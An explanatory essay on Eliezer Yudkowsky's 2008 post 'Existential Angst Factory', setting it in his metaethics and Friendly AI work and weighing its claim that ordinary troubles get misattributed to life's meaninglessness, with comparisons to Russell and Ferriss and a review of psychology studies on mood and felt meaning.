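# Yudkowsky's "Existential Angst Factory" (2008): blaming philosophy for ordinary unhappiness

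## The 2008 post and its part in the work on Friendly AI

In *Existential Angst Factory*, a short essay of 19 July 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that most people who think they suffer because life is meaningless are unhappy about something ordinary, such as a bad relationship or a lack of money. He thought they had lost hope of fixing the problem and so blamed the universe.

Yudkowsky was 28 when he wrote the post. In 2000 he had founded the nonprofit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to MIRI's own history, the founders at first wanted to speed up the arrival of AI smarter than people, and Yudkowsky came to see between 2000 and 2003 that giving such an AI human values would be a problem. From 2006 he wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, morality and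 AI, partly to draw people into the field. Most of the early ones appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human thinking that he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. The community site LessWrong grew out of these posts.

Yudkowsky hoped to build what he called Friendly AI, an artificial intelligence designed so that its actions are good for people. The name goes back at least to his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), where "Friendly" means benevolent. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he described the task as harder than wiping out the human species, which he thought a well-meaning programmer could do in several ways. One is to tinker with designs until something starts to improve itself. Another is to work out how to keep a machine's goal fixed through every round of self-improvement, but then choose a goal that does not do what the programmer thinks it does.

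Choosing the goal well requires knowing what "right" refers to. That question belongs to metaethics, the study of what words like "right" and "should" mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true. Whether it is right to eat meat is a question of ethics, while metaethics covers whether there is any fact for the answer to match. Yudkowsky approached metaethics as a reductionist, holding that everything, including minds and values, consists of parts that obey physical law. Some people find this view bleak because if the world is particles and no particle carries a value, then perhaps nothing matters. Existential angst is distress of this kind, which the sufferer attributes to life, morality or the universe having no meaning.

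### Why an AI builder would ask what "right" means

How to build a Friendly AI depends on what morality turns out to be. If moral truth is a fact like the mass of the electron, and any intelligent enough mind will discover it and act on it, then the builder can concentrate on making the machine intelligent. But if "right" names something that human brains work out by a process other minds need not share, then more intelligence only makes a machine better at achieving whatever goals it has, and someone has to build in a concern for right and wrong from the start.

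Yudkowsky had once believed the first of these. He describes and criticizes the belief in *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008), which he published the day before *Existential Angst Factory*. In 1999 he thought he had no information at all about morality. Evolution had given him his moral feelings, and he saw no reason to trust evolution. For all he knew, morality demanded the extermination of the human species, and in that case he saw no virtue in objecting, since extinction would by definition be what should happen. He thought killing people was probably wrong, but he wasn't sure. He therefore wanted to build a superintelligence, an AI far cleverer than any person, and let it reason about the matter. He believed its intelligence would guarantee that it found the right answer. He later called this imaginary mind a "ghost of perfect emptiness".

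The plan to have a superintelligence discover what is right breaks down before anyone writes any code. The AI would need some procedure for discovering it. If the programmer did not write that procedure, an earlier version of the AI must have produced it using its own procedure, which came from a still earlier version. The chain ends in a program written by a human, who must choose one that leads to morality and not somewhere else. The plan leaves open how to make that choice.

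Yudkowsky borrows here Marcello Herreshoff's remark that people run a program only when they do not know its output but do know some important fact about that output. Someone who asks a computer for the millionth digit of pi does not know which digit will come up, but does know that it will be the millionth digit of pi, because they know what pi is and why the method works. A person who knows nothing about morality has no such fact, and so can never say that the output of a program, however intelligent, is morality.

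Yudkowsky appeals to the "no free lunch" theorems of computer science, which by his account show that no plan does better on average than any other in a completely random universe. A person who knows nothing about morality therefore has no reason to expect one procedure for computing it to work better than another, or one procedure for choosing procedures to work better than another. A commenter objected that the universe is not completely random and that the theorems concern an average over all the goals a plan might serve. The correction is fair, but if anything it helps the argument, because anyone who knows nothing about morality has to treat every possible goal as a candidate for it.

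An empty mind would not notice that it ought to think about morality, though the younger Yudkowsky assumed it would. Thinking is a particular computation, and a machine does not perform it automatically. To decide to think, the machine would need a reason to expect that computation to do better than a Ouija board, and a way to read the result as an answer.

The programming problem rests on a problem about words. A man who believes that beavers live in deserts, are pure white and weigh 300 pounds has no beliefs about beavers at all, not even false ones. Yudkowsky takes this example from the philosopher Donald Davidson and applies it to himself. If he had known nothing about right and wrong, he would have meant nothing by the words, and his confession of ignorance would have been like saying "I don't know what is wakalixes", so he must have known something. Eleven days later, in *The Meaning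 of Right* (2008), he made the point again by arguing that a person who knows nothing about morality has no grounds for denying that all of it comes down to doing whatever Emperor Ming says.

A person can know such things without being able to state them. Yudkowsky compares this to a scientist who has read some Karl Popper, thinks he knows what "evidence" means, and then meets the proofs behind Bayesian probability and changes his definition. The scientist didn't know beforehand that such a proof existed, yet something in his brain was ready to find it convincing. "I'll know it when I see it" is a sensible attitude to morality for the same reason, but it relies on a brain that evolution made. Rejecting everything that evolution supplied would also mean rejecting the intuition that evolution is a poor guide to morals. So Yudkowsky advises his former self to accept a few starting points, such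 as that joy is better than sorrow, other things being equal, and to criticise them later if he finds grounds to.

A reader replied that Yudkowsky had conflated two worries. Yudkowsky had asked what would make a morality that no human could ever recognise any better than a stone tablet reading "Thou shalt murder". The reader pointed out that this is a worry about arbitrariness, and that intuitions in human DNA look just as arbitrary as words on a stone. Morality, the reader argued, might still be entirely unknown, at least for a while. The objection has some philosophical force, but it does not make the 1999 plan workable. Even if morality is written on a tablet somewhere, a programmer cannot write a program to find it when nobody knows where it is or what would distinguish it.

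The argument shows that some knowledge is necessary, but not how much. Yudkowsky's own 2004 proposal for Friendly AI required surprisingly little. As LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* summarises it, an AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Its programmers would not have to know which acts are right, only that the answer should be sought in human minds, which is already a claim in metaethics.

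### The post's place in the series

"Existential Angst Factory" is the twentieth of 38 posts in LessWrong's *Metaethics sequence*, most of which Yudkowsky published between 20 June and 22 August 2008. He labels it a follow-up to the fifth post, "The Moral Void", where he holds that people could choose to help each other even if there were no morality. The twenty-sixth post, "The Meaning of Right" (29 July), contains his theory of what "should" stands for, and he calls it the culmination of the series.

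The post discusses unhappy heiresses and failed skiing trips, and looks out of place in the work on Friendly AI. Yudkowsky explains its inclusion in his opening lines, where he says that one of his "secondary reasons" for discussing the nature of morality is that people use the idea that it is rational to find life meaningless as an excuse for avoiding rationality. Towards the end he adds that someone who understands morality will know that their constant unhappiness has some cause other than an empty universe. These points may benefit the reader, but they don't help anyone write an AI.

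The post's connection to the work on Friendly AI is indirect. *The Meaning of Right* asks readers to accept that rightness is something human brains compute, and a reader who dreads that thought may resist it even if the arguments are good. Yudkowsky plainly expected some readers to be troubled. He opens that post by disclaiming responsibility for any "unnecessary angst" in people who start there, and more than once he sends worried readers back to an earlier post for reassurance. *Existential Angst Factory* provides some of that reassurance in advance, since a reader it persuades will no longer suspect that reductionism is making them miserable.

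So the post removes a fear but supplies no part of the design. Yudkowsky's cross-references support this. *The Meaning of Right* opens with a list of nine earlier posts that it continues or follows up, ending in an ellipsis. The list includes *Could Anything Be Right?* and *The Moral Void* but not *Existential Angst Factory*, although he does link to it. A reader who skipped that post would still have every step from the failure of the empty superintelligence to the final theory.

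### What happened to the post and to the plan

That winter Yudkowsky linked back to the post from at least three essays in his series on "Fun Theory", which is about what would make life in a very good future worth living. The post is now on LessWrong, where readers have given it 85 points, compared with 62 for *The Meaning of Right*. A project that reposted the old essays in order put it up for new discussion on 7 July 2012. Commenters still link to it, sometimes in threads where someone is looking for help, such as "How to not be a fatalist?" (2013) and "Coping with Deconversion" (linked in February 2026).

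"Existential Angst Factory" is not in *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, an ebook that Rob Bensinger announced in 2015. The book collects 333 essays that Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009 and puts them in a new order. Its part on value theory includes "Could Anything Be Right?", but the contents page does not list "The Moral Void" or "The Meaning of Right". Judging by titles, the book includes twelve of the 38 metaethics posts. Bensinger's *Original Sequences* keeps the 2008 list, with "Existential Angst Factory" at number twenty.

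MIRI never built its Friendly AI. Wei Dai, who had argued against the plan since 2004, reopened the dispute in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). Among other criticisms, Dai says MIRI was "rolling their own metaethics": a small team meant to put a new and controversial philosophy into a world-changing AI, which Dai thinks would have been a bad idea even if the engineering had been easy. The engineering was hard, and Dai says this was the main reason MIRI dropped the plan. One commenter says MIRI switched around 2016 to the goal of a more limited AI, meant only to stabilise the world. MIRI now writes that its efforts failed to prevent an emergency and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI the values its makers intend. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a similar case in their book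 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) paraphrases them as arguing that training an AI does not let anyone predict what it will want once it is far more powerful. If so, even a correct theory of "right" would be of little use, because a builder would have no reliable way to put it into an AI. In August 2026 Yudkowsky debated the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving and said he expected "superalignment", alignment for machines smarter than people, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions. Irving signalled strong disagreement, according to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026).

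## How ordinary unhappiness comes to be blamed on the universe

The main example in *Existential Angst Factory* is a person stuck in an unsatisfying relationship. They go on a skiing trip, eat some chocolate and do volunteer work at a charity, but they are still unhappy. They decide that skiing, chocolate and charity are all meaningless and that life is an "endless stream of woe". They blame this on the universe being a "mere dance of atoms".

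None of these remedies changes the relationship, so the person has learned only that skiing, chocolate and charity don't fix bad relationships. But the person concludes that the remedies are worthless, and then that everything else is too.

In another example, a poor person finds that nothing they do ends their poverty, and after a while both the poverty and the misery seem to be just how life is. A rich heiress has already solved the only problem she knew how to solve, lack of money, so if she is still unhappy, she infers that life itself must be at fault. Yudkowsky suggests that she may lack a satisfying romantic relationship or may not know how to turn money into happiness.

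His last example, the only one that comes with a prediction, is someone who weighs 560 pounds and suffers from existential angst. He says stomach-reduction surgery "might drastically change their views of the metaphysics of morality". The surgery would give the patient no new arguments about morality, so if their views changed afterward, arguments were probably not why they had held them.

### The argument in four premises

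Yudkowsky doesn't number his premises, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person has a lasting, ordinary problem that makes them unhappy, and eventually they stop thinking of it as something they could solve.
2. Their unhappiness then seems to be a background fact with no particular cause.
3. The people around them have supplied an explanation, which is that life is meaningless and that it is rational to suffer because of it.
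4. They accept the explanation and so work on the wrong problem, or on none, and the original problem remains.

The heiress doesn't quite fit the first premise, because she hasn't lost hope of solving her problem; she never found out what it was. Yudkowsky allows for this later in the post, where he says that people may have failed to identify their problem and that schools don't teach them how. The premise should also cover people who never started thinking about their problem, not only those who stopped.

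Several comments bear on the third premise. One reader had never heard of anyone who said they were depressed because life is meaningless, and thought depressed people more often believe that something is wrong with themselves or their surroundings. Other readers in the thread describe feeling depressed because life seems meaningless, so this does happen, although a post about existential angst will naturally attract people who feel that way. Another commenter said that the ancient Greeks believed in gods whose purposes for humans were trivial or hostile, and so had to find their own purpose just as an atheist does. If that is right, the idea that people have no purpose without a god comes from particular religions, and people pick it up from those around them.

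A third reader applied this to people who leave Christianity, who often fall out with their family and church leaders at the same time. The reader blamed the crisis that follows on those losses rather than on atheist beliefs. If so, this would be a good example of Yudkowsky's pattern, since the sufferer blames a bleak idea for distress caused by an ordinary loss. But because the loss and the change in belief happen together, the timing can't show which one caused the crisis.

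Even if all four premises are true, they show only how someone could come to blame the universe by mistake, not how often this happens. Yudkowsky says he "suspects" most existential angst is of this kind, but he supports this with hypothetical people rather than a survey or real cases. Near the end, he drops the "most" without justification and flatly tells readers who can't even imagine what would make them happy that this is because they are "still solving the wrong problem".

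### Why the argument needs neither Freud nor a meaning of life

In Yudkowsky's account, someone in a bad relationship may know that it is bad but have stopped hoping that things could be different, so the relationship doesn't come to mind when they ask why they are unhappy. Someone who has slept badly for ten years might similarly forget to mention it to a doctor. Yudkowsky says twice that his account doesn't need Freudian repression, in which the mind keeps a painful thought out of awareness and puts something else in its place.

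Yudkowsky's advice works best if most sufferers are discouraged rather than hiding a problem from themselves, though he doesn't show that they are. Telling people to look harder will probably fail if they hide the problem because it hurts to look at it. Discouraged people are easier to help because they have no motive for missing the answer when someone points to it.

The argument also doesn't depend on life having a meaning. Even if life is meaningless, someone who believes so can be wrong about why they are unhappy. One commenter wrote that, in their experience, believing life to be meaningless had been compatible with happiness, and Yudkowsky could accept that without changing his argument.

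Yudkowsky ends with a practical test, in which the sufferer keeps searching until they can picture a state of affairs where the angst seems as if it should go away. Suppose someone pictures themselves in a happy marriage and finds that the dance of atoms no longer bothers them. The atoms are the same in both lives, so they can't be the whole cause of the misery, and the lack of a happy marriage looks like a better candidate.

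The test has weaknesses, and Yudkowsky grants that it "might (or might not)" reveal the real problem. It relies on people predicting their own feelings, which the heiress is bad at. Two causes may also work together, so that the thought of an empty universe hurts only someone who is already lonely. Yudkowsky allows for this when he says that the belief may be "one more factor" in human unhappiness. And some people will picture a universe that contains God or has a purpose written into it, in which case the test points to philosophy as the source of their unhappiness.

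### What Yudkowsky took from Timothy Ferriss

Yudkowsky says he first got the general idea while reading Timothy Ferriss's *The 4-Hour Workweek* (2007), a bestseller about building a business that runs itself and living on the income. In the passage he quotes, Ferriss imagines someone who achieves ten goals and asks what made the effort worthwhile. Ferriss says most people would answer happiness, but he thinks that word has become too vague to be useful. He proposes that the opposite of happiness is boredom, not sadness, so people should pursue excitement, which he calls "the cure-all". He also says that living like a millionaire requires doing interesting things as well as owning enviable ones.

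Yudkowsky saw the quoted passage as an example of "SolvingTheWrongProblem", which he calls an anti-pattern, a programmers' word for a common approach to a problem that reliably goes badly. The passage describes this pattern without using the phrase. A bored person who thinks they lack possessions will keep buying them and stay bored. Yudkowsky kept this structure but considered a wider range of possible underlying problems.

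Yudkowsky adds that he isn't a fan of Ferriss and doesn't endorse all of the passage, but he never says which parts he rejects. A reader called Joe later asked what he objected to and got no reply in the thread. Yudkowsky's own examples suggest one disagreement, because excitement doesn't cure poverty or a bad relationship. Another reader remarked that if excitement were the same as happiness, we should all throw ourselves into the tiger cage, and that contentment and tranquillity are rather sedate.

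Ferriss's later experience fits Yudkowsky's version better than his own earlier one. In the podcast *The 4-Hour Workweek Revisited*, Ferriss (2018) said the chapter of his book he would most like to expand is "Filling the Void", about what to do once money is no longer a worry. He said people who succeed with his method often have time and income, but their friends are still at work all day, and what began as a celebration becomes "very, very lonely". Others keep working because the business has become their identity. Like the heiress, these people have solved the problem they knew how to solve. Ferriss relies on his impressions of readers and successful acquaintances, so this isn't strong evidence, but the trouble he describes is mostly isolation, not boredom.

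In *A Review of Tim Ferriss' "The 4-Hour Work Week"*, Seah reports that Ferriss thinks large questions about life cause stress because people word them badly. He recommends that people stuck on such a question ask whether they have settled on one meaning for each term, and whether they could act on an answer to improve anything. "Is life meaningless?" does poorly on the first test and arguably on the second. Yudkowsky instead wrote a whole series to work out what the terms mean.

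### Bertrand Russell's version of 1930

The philosopher Bertrand Russell had made much the same argument in *The Conquest of Happiness* (1930), though Yudkowsky doesn't mention him. In the second chapter, on "Byronic unhappiness", Russell discusses people who blame their sorrows on the nature of the universe and think this is the only rational attitude. He believes they are sincere but are "putting the cart before the horse". In his view, they are unhappy for a reason they don't know about, and the unhappiness makes them dwell on the unpleasant features of the world.

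He supports this by separating a mood from the arguments people give for it. A lucky event or a change in bodily condition can lift a mood, he says, but an argument can't. He had often felt that all is vanity, and it was having to act, not philosophy, that got him out of it. A parent whose child is ill may be unhappy but will not feel that nothing matters. A rich man who feels that all is vanity would stop feeling that way about his next meal if he lost his money.

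Russell also points out that the pessimists contradict each other. Ecclesiastes laments that there is nothing new under the sun, while the American critic Joseph Wood Krutch, whose book *The Modern Temper* is Russell's main target, complains that there are too many new things. Russell argues that if novelty and its absence are equally depressing, neither is likely to be the true cause of despair. This is a better argument for misattribution than anything in Yudkowsky's post, because it relies on what pessimists wrote. It isn't conclusive, since two people can despair for different reasons.

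His historical evidence is weaker. He says people have rarely despaired more than in the thirteenth century, when nearly everyone in Europe had the faith whose loss Krutch regrets, and quotes the friar Roger Bacon at length to prove it. He attributes the despair to "war, poverty, and violence". But in the quoted passage Bacon complains about greedy and lecherous clergy, not about life having no meaning, so the passage shows only that a religious age can be gloomy.

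Russell and Yudkowsky agree on the central point, but there are several differences:

- **Whose unhappiness they mean.** Russell sets aside anyone without enough food, shelter or health, because he is writing about the day-to-day unhappiness of people with no obvious outward cause for it. Yudkowsky puts poverty and extreme weight among his main examples.
- **What is wrong with the rich.** Russell thinks the rich man suffers because he gets what he wants too easily, and that going without some things is an essential part of happiness. Yudkowsky's heiress still lacks something, and would be happier if she got it.
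- **How the cause stays hidden.** Russell says the sufferers are unaware of it, and he traces some modern cynicism to old moral ideals that survive in the unconscious. This is close to the Freudian story that Yudkowsky does without.
- **What to do.** Yudkowsky tells people to find the problem. Russell thinks they can recover without finding it. He advises gifted young men with nothing to do to give up writing and become, for example, a pirate or a king in Borneo, until physical needs take up most of their energy.

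Russell also gives beliefs a larger role than the second chapter suggests. In his first chapter he says that ordinary unhappiness is very largely due to "mistaken views of the world", along with mistaken ethics and habits. He probably means views about sin and success more than views about what the universe is made of. Still, if a wrong view of sin can make someone miserable, it isn't obvious why a bleak view of the universe never could. Russell was often close to suicide in his youth, and he credits his recovery partly to no longer wanting knowledge that was beyond doubt, which is a philosophical desire.

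Russell agrees with Ferriss that excitement is the opposite of boredom, but he denies that this makes it the same as pleasure. A man being chased by enemies isn't bored, but he isn't enjoying himself either. Russell adds that too much excitement, like too much pepper, dulls the senses, so a person needs ever stronger doses. He concludes that a happy life must be largely quiet.

### Depression with no problem behind it

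Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected that some people are unhappy because of their brains rather than their circumstances. One said that unhappiness is often an unsolved problem of bioengineering, and that the post might give such people bad advice and false hope. A commenter called poke described constant despair, unrelated to events, from age 11 to the early twenties. Another reader, who had been in hospital with depression and could always identify the causes in their life, asked what the despair was about. Poke answered that it had never seemed to have any content.

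Yudkowsky replied by adding a paragraph to the post. He wrote that, as far as he knew, "random acts of brain chemistry" can indeed cause depression in someone whose life is otherwise fine. But blaming their depression on existential issues still wouldn't help such a person, because it might keep them from trying medication.

This is a reasonable reply, but it concedes more than he admits. The first premise required an ordinary problem that the sufferer had stopped trying to solve, and poke may have had none. That leaves only the weaker claim that the universe isn't to blame. The advice must also change, because a person with this kind of depression needs a doctor and could waste years looking for a hidden flaw in their marriage. One commenter had lived with someone like this, who kept blaming social events for a depression that seemed to have little to do with them. So people can also wrongly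 blame ordinary problems for their depression, and someone who has absorbed the main text of the post without the addendum may be more prone to this.

Life events and biology are also hard to separate. One reader cited a claim from the book *The Noonday Demon* that the first episodes of depression follow events in a person's life, while later ones need less and less to set them off. If so, the original problem could be real, but solving it could come too late to help. Another commenter's depression began with trouble in their life and some existential worries, then became almost entirely physical. They lost 20 pounds, barely slept for five months and were convinced they were failing physics, though their mark was 99.6. A mood strong enough to produce a false belief about a physics mark could presumably also produce one about the worth of life, which can't be checked in the same way.

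Russell wrote *The Conquest of Happiness* before there were antidepressants. An online reviewer quotes his guess in the book that advances in biochemistry might one day give everyone tablets to ensure "an interest in everything". Russell had already said that a change in the body can end a mood, so he would have had less trouble with the objection than Yudkowsky did.

### Whether "keep searching" could ever turn out wrong

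Yudkowsky's advice to keep searching looks impossible to refute, because finding an ordinary problem supports him and finding nothing only means the person hasn't searched for long enough. The addendum makes this worse by letting anyone who has searched everywhere blame the remaining misery on brain chemistry. Since the theory can explain every possible result, no result gives a reason to believe it.

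Yudkowsky describes a case that would count against him. He says there may be a "legitimate problem" if someone has a loving relationship, enough money, good health and exciting work, believes they are doing good in the world, and is still unhappy because the universe seems empty. But he also requires them to have signed up for cryonics, the freezing of a body at death in the hope that future doctors can revive it. Very few people have signed up, and several commenters objected to the condition. One pointed out that cryonics would only delay death. With a list this demanding, Yudkowsky could tell almost any unhappy person that they still have something else to fix.

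The objection is strongest against the unqualified sentence near the end of the post, where Yudkowsky tells readers what their problem is. It is weaker against his claim that most existential angst has ordinary causes, because that claim could be shown to be false. Researchers could follow people who say they suffer because life is meaningless and see how many still say so after they find a partner, leave a bad job or get treatment. If most still did, Yudkowsky would be wrong. Psychologists have tested part of the mechanism in experiments on how mood affects people's sense of meaning.

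Like "check the fuse first," the advice to keep searching for an ordinary cause doesn't have to be refutable, only worth the effort on average. It probably is for someone who has never looked, and less so for someone who has looked for years.

### The genetic fallacy

Even if a man thinks life is meaningless because his marriage is unhappy, it doesn't follow that life has a meaning. That inference would be an example of the genetic fallacy, which Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* defines as endorsing or condemning an idea based on its past rather than on its present merits.

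Yudkowsky knew this well. Eight days before the post on angst, he had published *The Genetic Fallacy*, which distinguishes what first caused a belief from all the evidence now available for and against it. His example is the chemist Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. A dream is a poor reason to believe anything about benzene, but chemists have since gathered so much evidence for the ring that the idea's origin no longer matters.

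He also thinks it makes sense to ask where an idea came from when there is no clear evidence either way, and he mentions that Hal Finney, one of his readers, suggested calling this the "genetic heuristic". People who discover that a source was unreliable should doubt everything they took from it, but they shouldn't simply adopt the opposite view, since a bad source can be right by accident.

If the man in the unhappy marriage thinks life is meaningless only because it feels that way, and the feeling comes from his marriage, then he no longer has a reason to believe it and should think again. If he also has an argument, for instance that values would have to be part of physics and aren't, then his marriage has no bearing on whether the argument works, and the argument still needs an answer.

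Strictly speaking, *Existential Angst Factory* doesn't commit the genetic fallacy, because it is about what causes people's unhappiness, not whether nihilism is true. The remark about surgery comes closest, since a reader could easily take it as a reason to dismiss the patient's views on morality. That would be a mistake by the rules in *The Genetic Fallacy*, where Yudkowsky warns against trusting accusations about a belief's origins when one dislikes the belief, and against "sagely psychoanalyzing" people when there are technical arguments to consider.

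The same caution applies to cheerful people. If a bad marriage can convince a man that life is meaningless, a good one can presumably convince him that it isn't, on no better evidence. Russell accepted this, writing that if reason were to decide between moods, there would be "quite as much reason for cheerfulness as for despair".

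## What studies show about unhappiness and felt meaninglessness

Yudkowsky's account relies on several claims that psychologists can test. One is that ordinary troubles such as loneliness make life feel less meaningful. Another is that people sincerely mistake the cause of a feeling, which is called misattribution. The account also requires the trouble to come before the sense of meaninglessness.

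### How psychologists measure felt meaning

Psychologists measure felt meaning with questionnaires that ask people how meaningful their own lives are. *Positive Affect and the Experience of Meaning in Life* (King, Hicks and colleagues, 2006) reports six studies of mood and felt meaning that use items from two older questionnaires, the Purpose in Life test and the Sense of Coherence scale. People rate statements such as "My personal existence is very purposeful and meaningful" from 1 to 7. They get no definition of "meaningful", so each person answers using their own.

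Some items on both questionnaires are about mood. One is about whether everyday activities are a source of "deep pleasure and satisfaction", and another is about whether daily tasks are "a painful and boring experience". An unhappy or bored person will score badly on these whatever they think about the meaning of life, so part of any correlation between unhappiness and low felt meaning comes from these items. This matters especially for boredom, which Ferriss thought was the real opposite of happiness. If bored people score low on the full Purpose in Life test, that may only be because it partly measures boredom.

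King and colleagues used only the Purpose in Life items that are about meaning. In one study, they also repeated their analysis with only the meaning items of the other scale. The correlation between good mood and felt meaning fell from 0.80 to 0.71, which is still very high (1 would be a perfect match).

Most people in these studies find life fairly meaningful. The 568 students in the first of the six studies averaged 5.23 out of 7 on the Purpose in Life items. *Beyond the Search for Meaning* (King et al., 2016) calls felt meaning "a surprisingly common human experience", and King's *The Commonplace Experience of Meaning in Life* compares it to oxygen. So the studies mostly compare people who find life quite meaningful with people who find it a little less so. Probably few participants resembled the sufferer in Yudkowsky's post.

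### Loneliness, mood and goals

The best evidence that an ordinary trouble lowers felt meaning comes from experiments on social exclusion. *Alone and Without Purpose* (Stillman, Baumeister and colleagues, 2009) reports four studies with 643 people in total. In the first, participants recorded a video introduction, and someone secretly working for the researchers watched it and then refused to meet them. In the second, the researchers excluded participants from a computerised ball-tossing game. In both, excluded people rated life as less meaningful than others did. In the third, loneliness predicted low felt meaning better than other strong candidates. The fourth supported Roy Baumeister's theory that felt meaning depends on having purpose, value, efficacy and self-worth.

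Because the researchers decided who would be excluded, the first two studies show that exclusion caused the drop. This broadly supports the post's example of the unsatisfying relationship. But if a snub from a stranger can change how people rate the meaning of their whole lives, that rating may not tell us much about someone who has been convinced for years that life is pointless. *Almost Everyone Loses Meaning in Life From Social Exclusion* extends the finding to people who do the excluding, so loneliness can't be the only thing that lowers the rating.

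Hicks et al. (2010) propose that people resist this kind of loss. They assume that people badly want to see their lives as meaningful, so someone who is thinking about loneliness will look for other evidence that life has meaning, such as being in a good mood, and will discount the loneliness. They tested this in a daily diary study and a series of experiments that brought loneliness to mind. If they are right, loneliness doesn't automatically lead people to conclude that life is meaningless, and Yudkowsky needs to explain why some people stop resisting that conclusion. Perhaps people who have been unhappy for a long time have no good moods to turn to.

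Felt meaning is also more closely related to mood than to goals. Among the 568 students, King and colleagues found that mood by itself accounted for 31% of the variation in felt meaning, and the students' ratings of their personal goals for 4%. In the next study, 86 students filled in forms twice a day for five days. They found a day more meaningful if they had been in a good mood. Working on their goals made no difference, though thinking about them did. The researchers admit that they measured goals less directly than mood, so the comparison somewhat favors mood. Still, the results fit the post's example of a person who takes up charity work and remains miserable.

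That person's view that such remedies are meaningless fits the evidence less well. King and colleagues had 99 students either read an uplifting passage, such as one by the Dalai Lama, or count the letter "e" in it. Students in a bad mood found both tasks about as meaningful as anyone else did. Those in a good mood found the reading more meaningful and the counting less. So a bad mood did not make the activities feel less meaningful. But the bad moods were only those the students arrived with. The researchers had tried to make some of them sad and failed, possibly because the room had no air conditioning during a heat wave.

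### Whether people misread their moods

Schwarz and Clore's *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983) provides the classic evidence on misattribution. The researchers asked 61 students to vividly describe a recent happy or sad event and then rate their lives. Students who described a sad event were less satisfied with life, unless the researchers had led them to blame their mood on something temporary and irrelevant.

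Looking back at the study, Schwarz and Clore (2003) say its design favoured a rival explanation. A student who has just described a sad event is in a low mood, but also has a sad fact about their life fresh in mind, and that fact alone might lower the rating. Blaming the mood on something else doesn't change the fact, but doing so still removed the effect, so the mood seems to have been responsible.

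In the second, more famous experiment, an assistant telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days. People called on rainy days were less satisfied with their lives, unless the caller had first drawn attention to the weather. Simonsohn (2015) points out in *Rain & Happiness* that the difference was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. The gap between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed is about 1.5 points. It is hard to believe that rain affects life satisfaction that much.

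Larger studies have not found the effect. Simonsohn describes an Australian survey with 90,000 observations, in which the weather made practically no difference, and an American survey of a million people, which found no effect either. The American researchers also checked unseasonable days, in case only surprising weather matters, and found no larger effect. Schwarz objected that the 1983 study was about misattributing moods, and that the surveys didn't measure mood. This objection is fair, because if rain barely changes anyone's mood, the surveys can't show what people do with a bad mood.

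Experiments that change mood directly are a better test. Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, reports that the earlier ones averaged 11 people per group. They typically found effects on life satisfaction of 1 to 2.5 standard deviations, at least as large as the procedures' usual effect on mood. That is implausible, because the procedures are supposed to affect life satisfaction only through mood. Yap and colleagues then ran nine replications with five to ten times as many people and found a combined effect of about 0.15 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, about 56% of the happier group would score above the sadder group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

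The remaining evidence supports only a weak influence of passing moods on how people judge their lives. Lucas thinks the process Schwarz and Clore described is probably real but its effect is too small to matter much for surveys. He also cites a study that followed people for three months and found that their moods varied considerably while their life satisfaction did not.

It isn't clear how much this weakens Yudkowsky's argument. The experimenters changed people's moods for a few minutes, and someone judging their whole life can also draw on years of memories. A person who has been miserable for ten years has fewer happy memories to offset the mood, so the effect could be much larger. But if that person concludes that their life is going badly, they are right. The mistake Yudkowsky describes is to then blame the universe, and none of these experiments tested whether people do that.

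King and colleagues studied felt meaning with a design similar to one used in the work on life satisfaction, which doesn't cover meaning. They had 194 first-year students read and write about one of three stories. In one the reader rescues a lost child, in another the reader crashes a car and kills a baby, and the third describes a student's plans for the day. Half of the students then saw a note saying that the story might have affected their mood, and that moods can affect how people think about life. The happy story raised felt meaning among students who didn't see the note, but students who read the happy story and then saw the note gave lower ratings.

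The crash story didn't lower felt meaning, but it also didn't make students reliably sadder than the neutral story did. So the experiment is some evidence that cheerful people misattribute their moods, but it leaves open whether unhappy people do, which the post's argument depends on. Even the result for cheerful people is shaky, because each group had about 32 students and the result barely reached statistical significance. Given what happened to the weather study, it needs a larger replication.

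If these researchers are right about misattribution, telling people where a mood came from changes what they conclude from it but may not change the mood itself. The heiress in the post might stop blaming the universe once someone explained her mistake, yet remain just as unhappy.

### Which comes first

In the experiments by Stillman and colleagues, exclusion came before the loss of meaning, but the experiments lasted only minutes. To see what happens over years, King and colleagues sent questionnaires to 266 adults: women who had divorced after more than 20 years of marriage, parents of children with Down's syndrome, and gay men and lesbians. Two years later, 145 of them answered again.

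Each time, people in better moods found life more meaningful. But after the researchers accounted for how meaningful people found life at the start, initial mood did not predict felt meaning two years later. Early felt meaning did not predict later mood either. The post's argument depends on unhappiness leading to a sense of meaninglessness, but the researchers found no sign of this over two years. They also found no sign that a sense of meaninglessness gradually makes people unhappy. They concluded that mood and felt meaning are linked mainly at any given moment. They acknowledged that the study may have been too small to detect a lasting effect, and nearly half of the original group had dropped out.

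The parents of children with Down's syndrome reported more meaning and better moods than the other two groups. They were not compared with parents in general, but the result is a reason not to guess from the outside whose life will seem meaningless.

Over shorter periods, mood does predict felt meaning. Two weeks after the 86 students finished their daily forms, King and colleagues asked them how meaningful their lives were overall. The answers correlated at 0.54 with the students' mood during those five days, and at only 0.34 with how meaningful they had rated those days. Mood may come first, but temperament could also explain both results, since cheerful people tend to be cheerful at both times.

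### Poverty and religion

Oishi and Diener (2014), in *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life*, found that people in poor countries reported more meaning in life than people in rich countries, though they were much less satisfied with their lives. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life*, the data came from a 2007 Gallup poll of more than 140,000 people in 132 countries that included the question "Do you feel your life has an important purpose or meaning?" Religion Unplugged's *Keys To Human Flourishing* describes the same pattern in another international survey. If poverty usually led people to conclude, as the poor person in the post does, that misery is just how life is, one would expect people in poor countries to find life less meaningful.

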